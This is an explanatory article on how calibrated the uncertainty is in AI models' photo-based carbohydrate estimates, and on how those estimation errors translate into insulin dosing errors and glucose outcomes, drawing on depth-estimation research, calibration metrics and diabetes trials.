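# Calibrated uncertainty in quantities that AI models estimate from images

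## Quantities from photographs, and what it means for their uncertainty to be calibrated

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. When asked, it will estimate quantities from a picture, such as the width of a table, the number of birds in a flock, or the weight of a portion of pasta. These estimates are of limited use without some idea of how far off they may be. This is especially important in diabetes care. People who take insulin at meals match the dose to the carbohydrate they are about to eat, and some diabetes apps now send a photograph of the plate to a vision-language model and show the user its carbohydrate estimate in grams. A badly wrong estimate can make the dose badly wrong too.

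### From the photograph to the dose

Suppose a model is estimating the carbohydrate in a mound of white rice from a photograph of a plate that also holds chicken in sauce. It first has to identify the rice. If it does so correctly, it might then judge the mound to be one US cup, about 240 millilitres. Composition tables work by weight, so the volume needs a density, which varies among types of white rice. ReciPal's *Rice, white, medium-grain, cooked* gives 186 g for a cup, while GetFoodFacts' *Rice, white, long-grain, regular, enriched, cooked*, which relays a US government record, gives 158 g. If the rice is medium-grain and weighs 186 g, it contains 53 g of carbohydrate, based on the 28.6 g per 100 g listed in *Rice, white, medium-grain, enriched, cooked*, an entry in the US Department of Agriculture's food database.

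The last step is to divide the grams of carbohydrate by the person's insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, which is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers. The result is the bolus, the dose taken at once for a meal. In an example from the UCSF Diabetes Teaching Center, a lunch with 60 g of carbohydrate at a ratio of 1:10 needs 60 ÷ 10 = 6 units. At the same ratio, the rice needs 5.3 units. Any correction for high blood glucose is added to this dose and doesn't depend on the photograph. Ratios range from about 4 to 30 g per unit or more, so a 10 g error changes the dose by 2.5 units at 4 g per unit and by a third of a unit at 30 g per unit.

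Now suppose the rice was long-grain. A cup weighs 158 g, and Matvaretabellen, the official Norwegian food table, lists cooked long-grain rice at 24.5 g of carbohydrate per 100 g, with more water than the American entry, so the cup contains 39 g of carbohydrate. A correctly identified and measured cup of white rice can therefore be counted as either 39 g or 53 g of carbohydrate, a difference of roughly one and a half units of insulin at a ratio of 1:10.

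Errors in these steps multiply. If the volume is 20% too high and the density 10% too high, the weight will be 32% too high; if the density is instead 10% too low, the weight will be only 8% too high. Misidentifying the food affects both the density and the composition estimates, since both depend on what the food is. *Food Portion Estimation* (Vinod and Zhu, 2026), a review of the field, describes networks that estimate grams or calories directly from pixels, without writing out these steps. Their answers still depend on size, density and composition, but nobody can see which of these caused an error.

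### Why one photograph leaves size open

Judging volume is the hard step, and a sharper camera does not cure it. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Metric3D v2*, set out the geometry of a simple pinhole camera, which rearranges to:

real size = image size × distance ÷ focal length

Image size is the extent of the object on the sensor, and focal length describes how strongly the lens magnifies. Both can be measured in pixels. If a plate spans 1,500 pixels and the focal length is 3,000 pixels, the plate is 20 cm wide if the phone was 40 cm away, 25 cm wide at 50 cm, and 30 cm wide at 60 cm. Phones usually store the focal length in the image file, but an ordinary photograph doesn't record the distance. Vinod and Zhu give the example of a small pizza close to the camera, which is geometrically indistinguishable from a large pizza further away. Recovering distance from one image is called *monocular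 depth estimation*. The review *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) describes the task as inherently ill-posed because scenes of different scale can produce identical pictures.

Models get round this by using the typical sizes of familiar objects, such as plates, forks and tables, which they learned in training. These cues are usually enough, but Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, found that they fail more often than average scores suggest. They tested 11 specialised depth models on 4,406 photographs of everyday scenes, and counted an image as a failure when fewer than half its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The lowest failure rate was 7.7%. In 78.8% of all failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the overall scale was wrong, which a single known length could in principle correct. When the same table was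 photographed bare and then with objects on it, 10 of the 11 models had a smaller average scale error with the objects present. This is mildly encouraging for meal photographs, which tend to include cutlery.

Any remaining error in scale produces a larger percentage error in volume, because volume is proportional to the cube of length. If every length is 10% too large, the volume is 33% too large (1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.33). The 53 g of rice becomes 71 g, and the dose rises from 5.3 to 7.1 units. Lengths 10% too small make the volume only 27% too small, so the same percentage error in length does more harm when it leads to too much insulin than when it leads to too little. *Implicit-Scale 3D Reconstruction for Multi-Food Volume Estimation from Monocular Images* (2026) tests current methods on scenes without rulers or marker cards, where plates and utensils are the only clues to scale. The best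 method was off by 21% in volume on average, which a length error of under 7% is enough to produce.

Even when the scale is known exactly, a photograph doesn't show what is inside the food or how dense it is. A camera records only surfaces, so any estimate of a burrito's filling or a lasagne's inner layers is a guess, as Vinod and Zhu point out. The same is true of any sugar or flour in the sauce on the plate of rice. Vinod and Zhu illustrate the density problem by comparing a fluffy croissant with a dense bagel. *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (Lian, 2026) shows how large this problem can get. Lian trained a model on weighed cafeteria dishes and tested it on studio photographs from another collection. It predicted about a third of the true weight for white rice and nearly four times the true weight for saltine crackers. This pattern fits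 a model that responds to how much food is visible and not to how heavy it is.

Some of this error will shrink as models improve, but the part that comes from a hidden filling or an unrecorded distance will not shrink much until the model gets more information, such as a packet label or the width of the plate. Until then, a calibrated model would give a wide range for a burrito and a narrow one for two slices of packaged bread.

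### Words for error and for uncertainty

The 53 g for the rice is a point estimate, a single number with no range. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as 40 to 70 g at 90%. Its width is the distance between its ends, here 30 g. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value, and 90% intervals are calibrated when their coverage is 90%. Coverage has to be measured over many meals, because any one interval either contains the true value or doesn't. Because it is an average, it can hide differences between kinds of meal. If the intervals contain the true value for all of 75 sandwiches but only 15 of 25 stews, overall coverage is 90% but coverage for stews is 60%, so the 90% figure would mislead someone who eats mostly stew.

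Two measures describe the point estimates themselves. Mean absolute error is the average size of the error, regardless of direction. Bias is error in a consistent direction, such as estimates that are always too low. Neither measure can replace the other, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out when errors are averaged with their signs. In Lian's test, the estimates for rice and crackers were far off in opposite directions, but the typical ratio of predicted to true weight across all 1,000 photographs was 0.96, which looks almost unbiased.

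*Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026) covers eight general-purpose models and 802 meals with weighed intake. With only a photograph from before the meal, a model could be nearly right on average about the energy people ate while badly underestimating the energy on the plate, because the food people left uneaten offset the underestimate.

Repeat-query spread is how much a model's answers vary when someone sends it the same image and prompt many times. It is calculated without the true value, so it cannot detect a consistent bias.

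Stated confidence is a probability or score that the model writes about its own answer, such as "85%". An estimate in grams is almost never exactly right, so someone has to choose a tolerance, perhaps 10 g either way, and count answers within it as good. How much error is acceptable when choosing a dose is a clinical question. Besides its meaning for intervals, calibration then also means that answers given with 80% confidence should be good 80% of the time.

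### Scoring the confidence

The usual score for that second kind of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, use the standard formula, which sorts answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

The sum runs over the bins, where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of good answers in the bin, and conf(b) is the average confidence there. A sum of zero means perfect calibration.

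Suppose a model makes one estimate for each of 100 meals. It gives 60 of the estimates a confidence of 90%, and 42 of those (70%) are good. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 22 of those (55%) are good. The gaps are 0.20 and 0.05, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. On average, the stated confidence differs from the actual share of good estimates by 14 percentage points.

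The model could reduce that to zero by attaching "64%" to every meal. Since 64 of the 100 estimates were good, there would be one bin, with confidence and accuracy both at 0.64. The model would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone decide which meals to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this case to explain why calibration needs a companion measure.

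The companion metric is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect answer drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that would be won, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that correct answers always have higher confidence than incorrect ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. In the example above, the original confidences have an AUROC of 0.58 and the constant 64% has exactly 0.5, but a buyer who compared only ECE would choose the constant.

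Real models can also produce confidence scores that look equally well calibrated but differ in how well they separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the confidence that one small model wrote down with a score from inside the network, for the same predictions on clean images. The two were indistinguishable on a calibration plot, but their AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.92, respectively. In text models, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.036 for stated confidence and 0.043 for agreement among repeated answers, a difference well within chance. Agreement was still more than twice as good at sorting answers into more and less reliable ones.

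Some researchers respond by dropping ECE. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses only AUROC, on the grounds that self-reported confidence is often on the wrong numerical scale even when its ranking is right. Using AUROC alone seems reasonable for comparing methods, but it is not enough for dosing, where an app that shows "45 to 60 g" needs the numbers to be right as well as their ranking.

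### Four properties that come apart

Accuracy, calibration, usefully narrow intervals and the ability to tell good estimates from bad are separate properties, as an example with invented numbers shows. Five models each give a 90% interval for each of 100 meals. Four of them make identical point estimates, which are off by 4 g on 60 simple meals, by 12 g on 30 harder ones and by 20 g on the last 10. The fifth, the "one-answer" model, estimates 60 g for every meal.

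| Invented model | Its 90% interval | Mean absolute error | Coverage | Average width | Wider for the worse estimates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | estimate ± 5 g | 8 g | 60% | 10 g | no |
| One-answer | 20 to 100 g, always | 23 g | 90% | 80 g | no |
| Even | estimate ± 13 g | 8 g | 90% | 26 g | no |
| Adaptive | ± 5 g on simple meals, ± 13 g on the rest | 8 g | 90% | 16 g | yes |
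| Shrunken | ± 1 g on simple meals, ± 3 g on the rest | 8 g | 0% | 4 g | yes |

The overconfident model is as accurate as any in the table, but its intervals miss the true value four times in ten. The one-answer model has perfect coverage, but at an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio of 1:10 its interval runs from 2 to 10 units of insulin, which is too wide to dose from. The even model gives a reliable and fairly narrow range, but users still can't tell which meals are harder to estimate. The adaptive model has all four properties, so an app could show its estimate for the 60 simple meals and ask the user a question about each of the other 40.

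The shrunken model's intervals never contain the true value, but they sort the meals exactly as well as the adaptive model's do. Multiplying every width by five raises coverage from 0% to 90%. A few weighed meals can correct bad calibration when the sorting is good, but rescaling the even model's intervals cannot make them sort the meals.

Suppose a sixth model is sent the same photograph 500 times, of a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate, and estimates 45 g every time. A range built from the spread of those answers would have no width and would miss the truth, and at 1 unit of insulin per 10 g, every dose would be 1.5 units short. *I Asked AI to Count My Carbs 27,000 Times*, a post on the diabetes-technology blog Diabettech, describes a real case of this, which it calls "precisely wrong". One model estimated about 28 g for a cheese sandwich with 40 g of carbohydrate in its bread, with almost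 no variation across 510 queries.

### Three ways to get an uncertainty

The simplest way is to ask. The prompt can request a confidence score or an interval along with the estimate. Borszukovszki and colleagues had three models give either a confidence or a 95% interval for questions about images, including counts of objects that are nearly impossible to count exactly. The prompt in the Diabettech test requires a score from 0 to 1 for every food item. It is an adaptation of one in real use, from iAPS, an open-source system for automated insulin delivery, in which software adjusts an insulin pump from glucose sensor readings. Asking takes a single query and works with commercial models whose inner workings are closed to outsiders. (Researchers who can open a model up may read a score from inside it, as in the comparison of 0.49 and 0.92, but an app that calls a commercial model over the internet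 often has no such access.)

Another way is to send the same query repeatedly and look at the spread. From 20 answers to the rice photograph, an app could drop the highest and the lowest and show the range of the other 18. It could also ask for a second photograph of the plate. Wang, Lane and Waki (2026), in *Toward Robust AI-Assisted Dietary Assessment for Diabetes Self-Management*, separate the variation between two pictures of one meal from the variation within each picture. If Y_A and Y_B are answers to pictures A and B, with averages μ_A and μ_B, then

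average of (Y_A − Y_B)² = (μ_A − μ_B)² + Var(Y_A) + Var(Y_B)

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose the view from above averages 50 g with a standard deviation of 3 g, and the view from the side averages 58 g with a standard deviation of 4 g. The sum is 64 + 9 + 16 = 89, and its square root is 9.4 g. Repeated queries on either picture alone would have shown a spread of 3 or 4 g. Wang and colleagues did not compare the answers with true values, so their method measures steadiness only.

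The remaining way is to run the model, unchanged, on meals of known weight and measure its errors. Lian measured them as ratios. On dishes held back from training, 90% of estimates were within a factor of 1.35 of the true weight, so Lian gave each new estimate an interval from the estimate divided by 1.35 to the estimate times 1.35. For an estimate of 100 g, that is 74 to 135 g. On 502 further dishes from the same cafeteria, these intervals contained the true weight 89.8% of the time. Conformal prediction is a related, formal method that guarantees coverage, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. If the same factor applied to the carbohydrate in the rice, the 53 g would become a range of 39 to 72 g, and the dose would be between 3.9 and 7.2 units.

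## What an error in a carbohydrate estimate does to blood glucose

Someone who knows the carbohydrate in a plate of rice only as a range still has to choose one dose of insulin. How much the choice matters depends on how too much or too little insulin affects blood glucose over the next few hours. A common convention accepts errors of up to 10 g of carbohydrate per meal. Roversi, Vettoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, trace this convention to a single experiment, which supported a narrower claim.

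### Where the 10 g rule comes from

In *Children and adolescents on intensive insulin therapy maintain postprandial glycaemic control* (2009), Smart, Ross and colleagues gave 31 young people three lunches on consecutive days, in random order, that differed only in containing 50, 60 or 70 g of carbohydrate. Each participant took the same insulin dose every day, calculated for 60 g from their usual insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, so the 50 g lunch simulated a 10 g overestimate and the 70 g lunch a 10 g underestimate. Glucose didn't differ between the lunches for two and a half hours. After that it was higher following the 70 g lunch, by up to 1.9 mmol/l (34 mg/dL) at three hours, but stayed within international post-meal targets. Hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose) was not significantly more common after any of the lunches, though a study of 31 people could easily miss a modest difference.

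A 10 g error therefore changed glucose late and by a tolerable amount. A follow-up by the same group doubled the largest error to 20 g, giving 34 young people breakfasts of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 g of carbohydrate, again with insulin for 60 g. After the 40 g breakfast, they had a one in three chance of hypoglycaemia between the second and third hour. After the 80 g breakfast, glucose was higher than after 60 or 70 g from two and a half hours onwards, and more often reached 12 mmol/l (216 mg/dL). *In Silico Validation of Personalized Safe Intervals for Carbohydrate Counting Errors* (Amorim, Miranda and Abreu, 2023) concludes from this work that errors of around 10 g on a 60 g meal are acceptable and errors of around 20 g may not be, though neither experiment tested an error of 15 g.

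It makes sense to state the rule in grams and not as a percentage, because entering 30 g for a 20 g snack produces the same surplus of insulin as entering 70 g for a 60 g lunch. But the same surplus affects people differently. Amorim and colleagues test a formula for a personal limit:

largest safe error = (ICR ÷ ISF) × the smaller of (G_H − G_T) and (G_T − G_L)

ICR is the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, and ISF, the insulin sensitivity factor, is how far one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose. G_T is the target glucose level, and G_L and G_H are the lower and upper ends of the acceptable range. With a target of 100 mg/dL and a range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, glucose can fall 30 mg/dL below the target or rise 80 mg/dL above it before leaving the range, so the lower end sets the limit.

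The simulated adults in the study had an average ratio of 15.9 g of carbohydrate per unit of insulin and an average sensitivity of 42.2 mg/dL per unit. Each gram of error therefore changes an average adult's glucose by 42.2 ÷ 15.9 = 2.7 mg/dL, and an error of about 11 g changes it by the full 30 mg/dL. For the average simulated child, each gram changes glucose by 4.4 mg/dL, and the limit is just under 7 g. Across all 33 virtual patients, the limits averaged 9.1 g, close to the familiar 10 g rule, but ranged from 5.4 to 16.6 g. Nine of the ten children whose limits the study lists had limits below 10 g, so an app that counts any estimate within 10 g as good would be too lenient for those nine.

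To test the limits, Amorim and colleagues simulated 450 meals over 90 days for each virtual patient, once without errors and nine times with errors of different sizes and directions. The patients took injections and had no automated pump. Among patients whose glucose always stayed between 70 and 180 in the error-free run, errors within the personal limit reduced *time in range*, the share of time glucose spends between those values, by less than one percentage point. When nearly every meal was overestimated by 1 to 1.5 times the limit, the patients spent 5% of their time below the range, while guidelines recommend less than 4%.

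The limits held up, but under favorable conditions. The same ratio and sensitivity determined both a patient's limit and that patient's doses, every day followed the same meal plan, and the analysis left out five patients whose glucose control was poor even without errors. Real people often start a meal with their glucose already away from the target, which uses up some of the 30 mg/dL.

### How people miscount

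People who count their own carbohydrates are often off by more than 10 g. Roversi and colleagues analysed 692 meals that 50 adults with type 1 diabetes ate over about three days, and compared each person's count with a dietitian's analysis of their food diary. A minus sign in the table means an underestimate.

| Carbohydrate in the meal | Mean error | Standard deviation | Largest underestimate | Largest overestimate |
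|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 20 g | +0.5 g | 4.8 g | 14 g | 17 g |
| 20 to 40 g | +0.8 g | 10.9 g | 24 g | 53 g |
| 40 to 60 g | −0.4 g | 12.0 g | 36 g | 70 g |
| 60 to 80 g | −7.0 g | 15.7 g | 56 g | 43 g |
| 80 to 100 g | −10.3 g | 21.3 g | 63 g | 56 g |
| over 100 g | −29.4 g | 33.4 g | 142 g | 43 g |

The participants underestimated about 63% of the meals, mostly the large ones. A straight line fitted to the data gives an average error of 10.5 g minus 0.28 times the carbohydrate in the meal, so the average error is zero at about 38 g and an underestimate of 17 g at 100 g. *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, a study of automatic meal detection, cites other data with a similar pattern, in which people overestimated 49% of meals with under 30 g of carbohydrate and underestimated 64% of those with 60 g or more.

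Only meal size, meal type and fibre helped much in predicting the error. Even the fuller of Roversi and colleagues' two models explained only about 35% of the variance, and neither education nor years on insulin made a detectable difference. Some of the unexplained variance may come from the dietitian's own errors, since nobody weighed the plates. The results for meals of 40 to 60 g are still worrying. The mean error was almost zero, but one person overestimated a meal by 70 g, which is seven surplus units of insulin at a ratio of 1 unit per 10 g.

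A consistent bias is less harmful than it looks, because the clinic can adjust the insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio to fit it, as Roversi and colleagues point out. But switching to a more accurate app can then cause an overdose. Suppose someone always counts a 100 g meal as 80 g, and their clinic has changed their ratio from 1 unit per 10 g to 1 unit per 8 g so that they still get 10 units. If an app correctly reports 100 g, the same ratio gives 12.5 units, which is 25% too much.

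Pump users may not enter their true estimate of the carbohydrate they eat. *Does minimed 780GTM insulin pump system affect energy and nutrient intake?* followed users of the MiniMed 780G, an automated insulin delivery system made by Medtronic. They entered 221 g of carbohydrate a day at three months and 230 g at six months, while their food diaries showed about 184 g. Their time in range rose slightly over the same period. The diaries may have left food out, or the users may have learned that entering more than they ate gave them the insulin they needed.

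### Why too much insulin and too little are different mistakes

Amorim and colleagues give the standard formula for a mealtime dose:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ ICR + (glucose now − target) ÷ ISF − insulin still active

A few hours after a meal, the same formula without the carbohydrate term gives the correction dose. Suppose someone has a target of 100 mg/dL, a sensitivity of 40 mg/dL per unit and 1 unit still active from lunch. If they underestimated the carbohydrate in lunch and their glucose is now 220 mg/dL, the formula gives 3 − 1 = 2 units, which they can take. If they overestimated it and their glucose is 60 mg/dL, the formula gives −1 − 1 = −2 units, but they can't take a negative dose. The surplus insulin keeps lowering their glucose, and the remedy is to eat sugar quickly or use glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose.

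That remedy works if somebody notices in time. In the follow-up experiment, the lows came two to three hours after the meal, when a person could be asleep or driving. Hypoglycaemia starts with shakiness and confusion, and severe cases can lead to seizures, loss of consciousness, coma and death. A single underestimate of the same size rarely causes an emergency, and there is usually time to correct it.

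Underestimates carry risks too, because they can leave glucose too high. Amorim and colleagues attribute most of the illness and death associated with diabetes to the complications of chronically high glucose, which include cardiovascular disease and damage to the eyes and kidneys. Peaks after meals may also do harm beyond raising average glucose. Marigliano, Piona and colleagues (2026) note in *Postprandial Glycemic Control With Automated Insulin Delivery With Control‐IQ Technology* that even brief peaks set off oxidative and inflammatory processes that impair the lining of blood vessels. An app that lowered every estimate would prevent some episodes of low glucose in the short term but cause more complications over the following decades.

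A second simulation, by Roversi, Vettoretti and colleagues in *Impact of Carbohydrate Counting Error on Glycemic Control in Open-Loop Management*, modeled 100 virtual adults over a week of meals, with average counting errors from −10% to +10% plus random scatter. Systematic underestimation added up to 5.2 percentage points of time above range, or about 75 minutes a day. Systematic overestimation added up to 0.8 points of time below range, or about 12 minutes a day. Guidelines allow up to 25% of time above range but only 4% below, so the smaller increase is not necessarily the lesser harm. Dividing each increase by its allowance is a crude way to compare them, and it gives nearly equal results, 0.21 for underestimation (5.2 ÷ 25) and 0.20 for overestimation (0.8 ÷ 4).

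This calculation is flawed because it counts a minute at 68 mg/dL the same as a minute at 35 mg/dL. But it suggests that the reasons to worry more about overestimates than underestimates are strongest for one large error at one meal, and much weaker for a small bias repeated every day.

### What automated insulin delivery absorbs

Automated insulin delivery systems can add insulin when glucose rises and cut the background supply, called basal insulin, when it falls. But most commercial systems still rely on people to announce their meals, and *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a 2026 review, says that wrong or missing entries impair glucose control after eating.

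Current automated insulin delivery systems compensate fairly well for missing insulin. In *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026), 20 adolescents ate breakfasts with 30 g of carbohydrate, some announced to the system and some not. An unannounced breakfast amounts to a 30 g underestimate. Average peak glucose was 226 mg/dL after unannounced breakfasts and 182 mg/dL after announced ones, and time in range over the next four hours was 67% and 83%, respectively. After four hours, glucose was on average within about 5 mg/dL of its starting level in both cases. Two hours after an unannounced breakfast, glucose had risen less on the MiniMed 780G (56 mg/dL) than on the Tandem t:slim X2 (87 mg/dL), although the two groups also wore different sensors. Time below range was 0.4% after unannounced breakfasts and 2.5% after announced ones, which is consistent with the idea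 that most of the risk of low glucose comes from the mealtime dose.

Surplus insulin is harder to correct, because pump software can only withhold basal insulin that it has not yet delivered. Marigliano and colleagues studied 25 adolescents who used the Tandem pump with Control-IQ software and whose programmed basal insulin came to about 3.2 units over three hours. If one unit covers 10 g of carbohydrate, withholding all of that insulin would offset an overestimate of about 32 g. Part of the reduction would come too late, because withholding insulin in the third hour does little about low blood glucose during that hour.

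Gingras, Smaoui and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, tested deliberate overestimates in a randomised trial. Their system asked for a meal category instead of a carbohydrate count, and gave insulin for a fixed 35, 65 or 95 g. Ten adults ate a 75 g breakfast twice, once with a bolus for 65 g and once for 95 g. Ten ate a 45 g breakfast with boluses for 35 g and 65 g, so both comparisons were between a 10 g underestimate and a 20 g overestimate. Median time below 4.0 mmol/l (72 mg/dL) was zero in every arm, and the differences were not significant. But all three episodes of hypoglycaemia followed overestimates, and all came between three and four hours after the meal, just before observation ended.

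The design made lows unlikely in several ways. The artificial pancreas could infuse glucagon as well as insulin, whereas the Medtronic and Tandem systems infuse only insulin. It also capped any mealtime bolus at 21% of the person's daily insulin. With the larger breakfast, the cap reduced the excessive bolus for seven of the ten participants and removed the error entirely for three of them. Median glucose before the meal was 7.3 to 9.0 mmol/l (131 to 162 mg/dL), so glucose had further to fall than from a target of 100 mg/dL. The trial is good evidence that a cap and glucagon help, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a 20 g overestimate on an insulin-only pump.

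Other trials have tested whether people on automated systems need to count carbohydrates at all. In *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* (Laesser, Piazza and colleagues, 2024), 43 young people using the CamAPS FX system spent three months counting grams and three months choosing among four preset meal sizes. Time in range was 70.7% with counting and 69.9% with presets, a difference well within the trial's 5-point margin. The gap seems wider on the 780G. *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery*, a 2025 review, cites a study in which time in range after a year was 80% for adolescents who counted and 73% for those who used simplified announcements. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a 2026 article on open-source systems, describes a residential camp where 16 adolescents spent three days entering exact amounts, three days entering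 rough sizes and three days entering nothing. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three conditions.

These results are reassuring about rough entries, but they don't show that errors are harmless. In a picture quiz at the start of the SMASH trial, participants' carbohydrate estimates were off by 23 g on average, so the trial compared one imprecise method with another. Presets also limit the size of an error, because nobody can enter 130 g for a 60 g plate if the largest option is 90 g. A photo app has no such limit unless its designers add one. A few meals with very large errors can also leave a three-month average unchanged.

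The same caution applies to a trial of SNAQ, a commercial meal-photo app, in 44 adults on automated insulin delivery. Piazza, Laesser and colleagues (2025), in *App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes*, found that time in range improved by 6.6 percentage points relative to the control group. Participants entered the app's carbohydrate figure only 19% of the time, and neither the size nor the direction of the difference between their figure and the app's significantly affected the outcome. But nobody knew how much carbohydrate the meals contained, so participants who entered a different figure may have been correcting the app's error. Piazza and colleagues suspect that the app helped mainly by making people think about their meals.

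Even a perfect carbohydrate count would not guarantee good glucose control, so an uncertainty range for carbohydrate covers only part of the uncertainty about glucose. The adolescents in Marigliano and colleagues' study ate three meals with equal calories, each with an insulin bolus based on its carbohydrate content. Their glucose was in range for 84% of the six hours after pasta but only 50% of the six hours after a high-protein pizza, although the software delivered 55% more insulin than the programmed basal rate after the pizza. Control-IQ gives at most one automatic correction an hour, limited to 60% of the calculated dose.

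### Choosing one figure from a range

If the two directions of error have different costs, the best figure to enter is generally not the middle of the range. Suppose that each gram of overestimate costs c_o and each gram of underestimate costs c_u, in whatever unit of harm one likes. Let F(q) be the probability, according to the model's predictive distribution, that the meal contains no more than q grams. Now raise the entered figure q by one gram. With probability F(q) the figure was already too high, and the extra gram costs c_o. With probability 1 − F(q) it was too low, and the extra gram saves c_u. Raising the figure pays until the two balance:

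c_o × F(q) = c_u × (1 − F(q)), so F(q) = c_u ÷ (c_u + c_o)

The figure that minimises expected harm is therefore a quantile of the distribution. It is the median if overestimates and underestimates are equally harmful, and the 25th percentile if overestimates are three times as harmful (c_o = 3c_u).

Suppose an estimate has a median of 60 g and a log-normal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution suits errors that multiply, as errors in volume and density do. If the 90% interval runs from 60 ÷ k to 60 × k, each end lies 1.645 standard deviations from the median on the logarithmic scale. The 25th percentile lies 0.674 standard deviations below the median, so it equals 60 ÷ k^0.41, where 0.41 is 0.674 ÷ 1.645. This gives 53 g when k is 1.35 and 45 g when k is 2. The table adds other cost ratios.

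| Cost of a gram over, relative to a gram under | Quantile | 90% interval 44 to 81 g (factor 1.35) | 90% interval 30 to 120 g (factor 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one third | 75th | 68 g | 80 g |
| equal | 50th | 60 g | 60 g |
| 3 times | 25th | 53 g | 45 g |
| 9 times | 10th | 47 g | 35 g |

None of this is dosing advice. The harm ratios are invented, and the comparison of minutes above and below range shows that any one of them would be hard to defend. Real harm is also not proportional to the error. In the feeding experiments, the first 10 g had little effect, but the next 10 g had a large one. Even so, two estimates with the same median can justify different doses, so an app that reports only "60 g" leaves out information the user needs.

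In this example, entering the 25th percentile instead of the median lowers the expected loss by about a fifth for both the narrow and the wide interval. Narrowing the interval from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.35 lowers it by more than half. When an estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2, asking the user for a packet label will probably help more than any adjustment to the number.

The result also holds only if the distribution is calibrated. Suppose a model reports a factor of 1.35 when its errors span a factor of 2. The user enters 53 g to be cautious, expecting a 25% chance that this is too high, but the true chance is 39%. If the width is right but the model is biased, so that the meals it estimates at 60 g have a true median of 50 g, the chance is 63%.

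## Meal-photo estimates compared with weighed food, dietitians and patients

The width of a carbohydrate range should depend on how far photo estimates usually are from the true amount. Researchers have measured this error for several apps and chatbots, and their main results seem to conflict, largely because the studies gave the models different inputs and measured error in different ways. One test found calorie counts about a third too low, while another found carbohydrate counts that matched those of clinicians.

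### Recent tests on weighed meals

The most exact reference comes from a research kitchen at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which weighs ingredients to a tenth of a gram. NIH researchers ran standardised photographs of 102 of its meals through four calorie-tracking apps (MyFitnessPal, LoseIt!, CalAI and Appediet). All four underestimated energy, by 250 to 345 kcal on average, and fat by about 30 g, according to HealthDay (2026). Fat supplies about 9 kcal per gram, so the missing fat accounts for some 270 kcal, most of the shortfall. Nutritional Outlook's *Study Finds Popular AI Calorie-Tracking Apps Underestimate Meal Energy* (2026) reports that the apps estimated carbohydrate more consistently than fat or protein, and that among a further 200 or so meals they did worse on ketogenic ones (high in fat and very low in carbohydrate). An app can therefore be badly wrong about calories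 but much closer on carbohydrate, the nutrient that sets the insulin dose. Neither article gives the carbohydrate error in grams, so readers cannot convert it into units of insulin.

Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation*, tested chatbots on 52 photographs of weighed food, mostly rice, pasta or potatoes with a protein source and vegetables. The models date from mid-2024 and are much less capable than current ones. The average percentage error on carbohydrate was 48% for ChatGPT-4o, 66% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 73% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one photograph, Claude mistook scrambled eggs for pasta and overestimated the carbohydrate by 1,788%. Without that photograph, its average error would be about 39%, the lowest of the three. Percentage errors get this large when a food contains almost no carbohydrate,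 so errors in grams are a better guide for insulin dosing. The mistake would still matter to someone on insulin, because a plate of pasta needs several units and a plate of eggs needs almost none.

For *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*, Lian, Lian and colleagues (2026) collected 150 foods from hawker centres, restaurants, shops and homes in Singapore. A dietitian who didn't know the models' estimates calculated the carbohydrate in each food from weighed portions, or from the label if the food was packaged. NutriDish, an app designed for Asian food, had a mean absolute error of 5.9 g, and 81% of its estimates were within 10 g. ChatGPT-5, which received a photograph and a six-word prompt, had a mean absolute error of 8.7 g, with 69% within 10 g.

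These are good results, but the foods' carbohydrate content was fairly easy to guess. Half of the foods contained between 26 and 44 g, so an app that always answered "35 g" would have been within 10 g for at least half. NutriDish's median error on the 44 packaged foods was only 0.1 g, although the carbohydrate values on the labels weren't visible. Lian and colleagues suspect that it had learned common products in training. On the other 106 foods, its average error was about 7.2 g.

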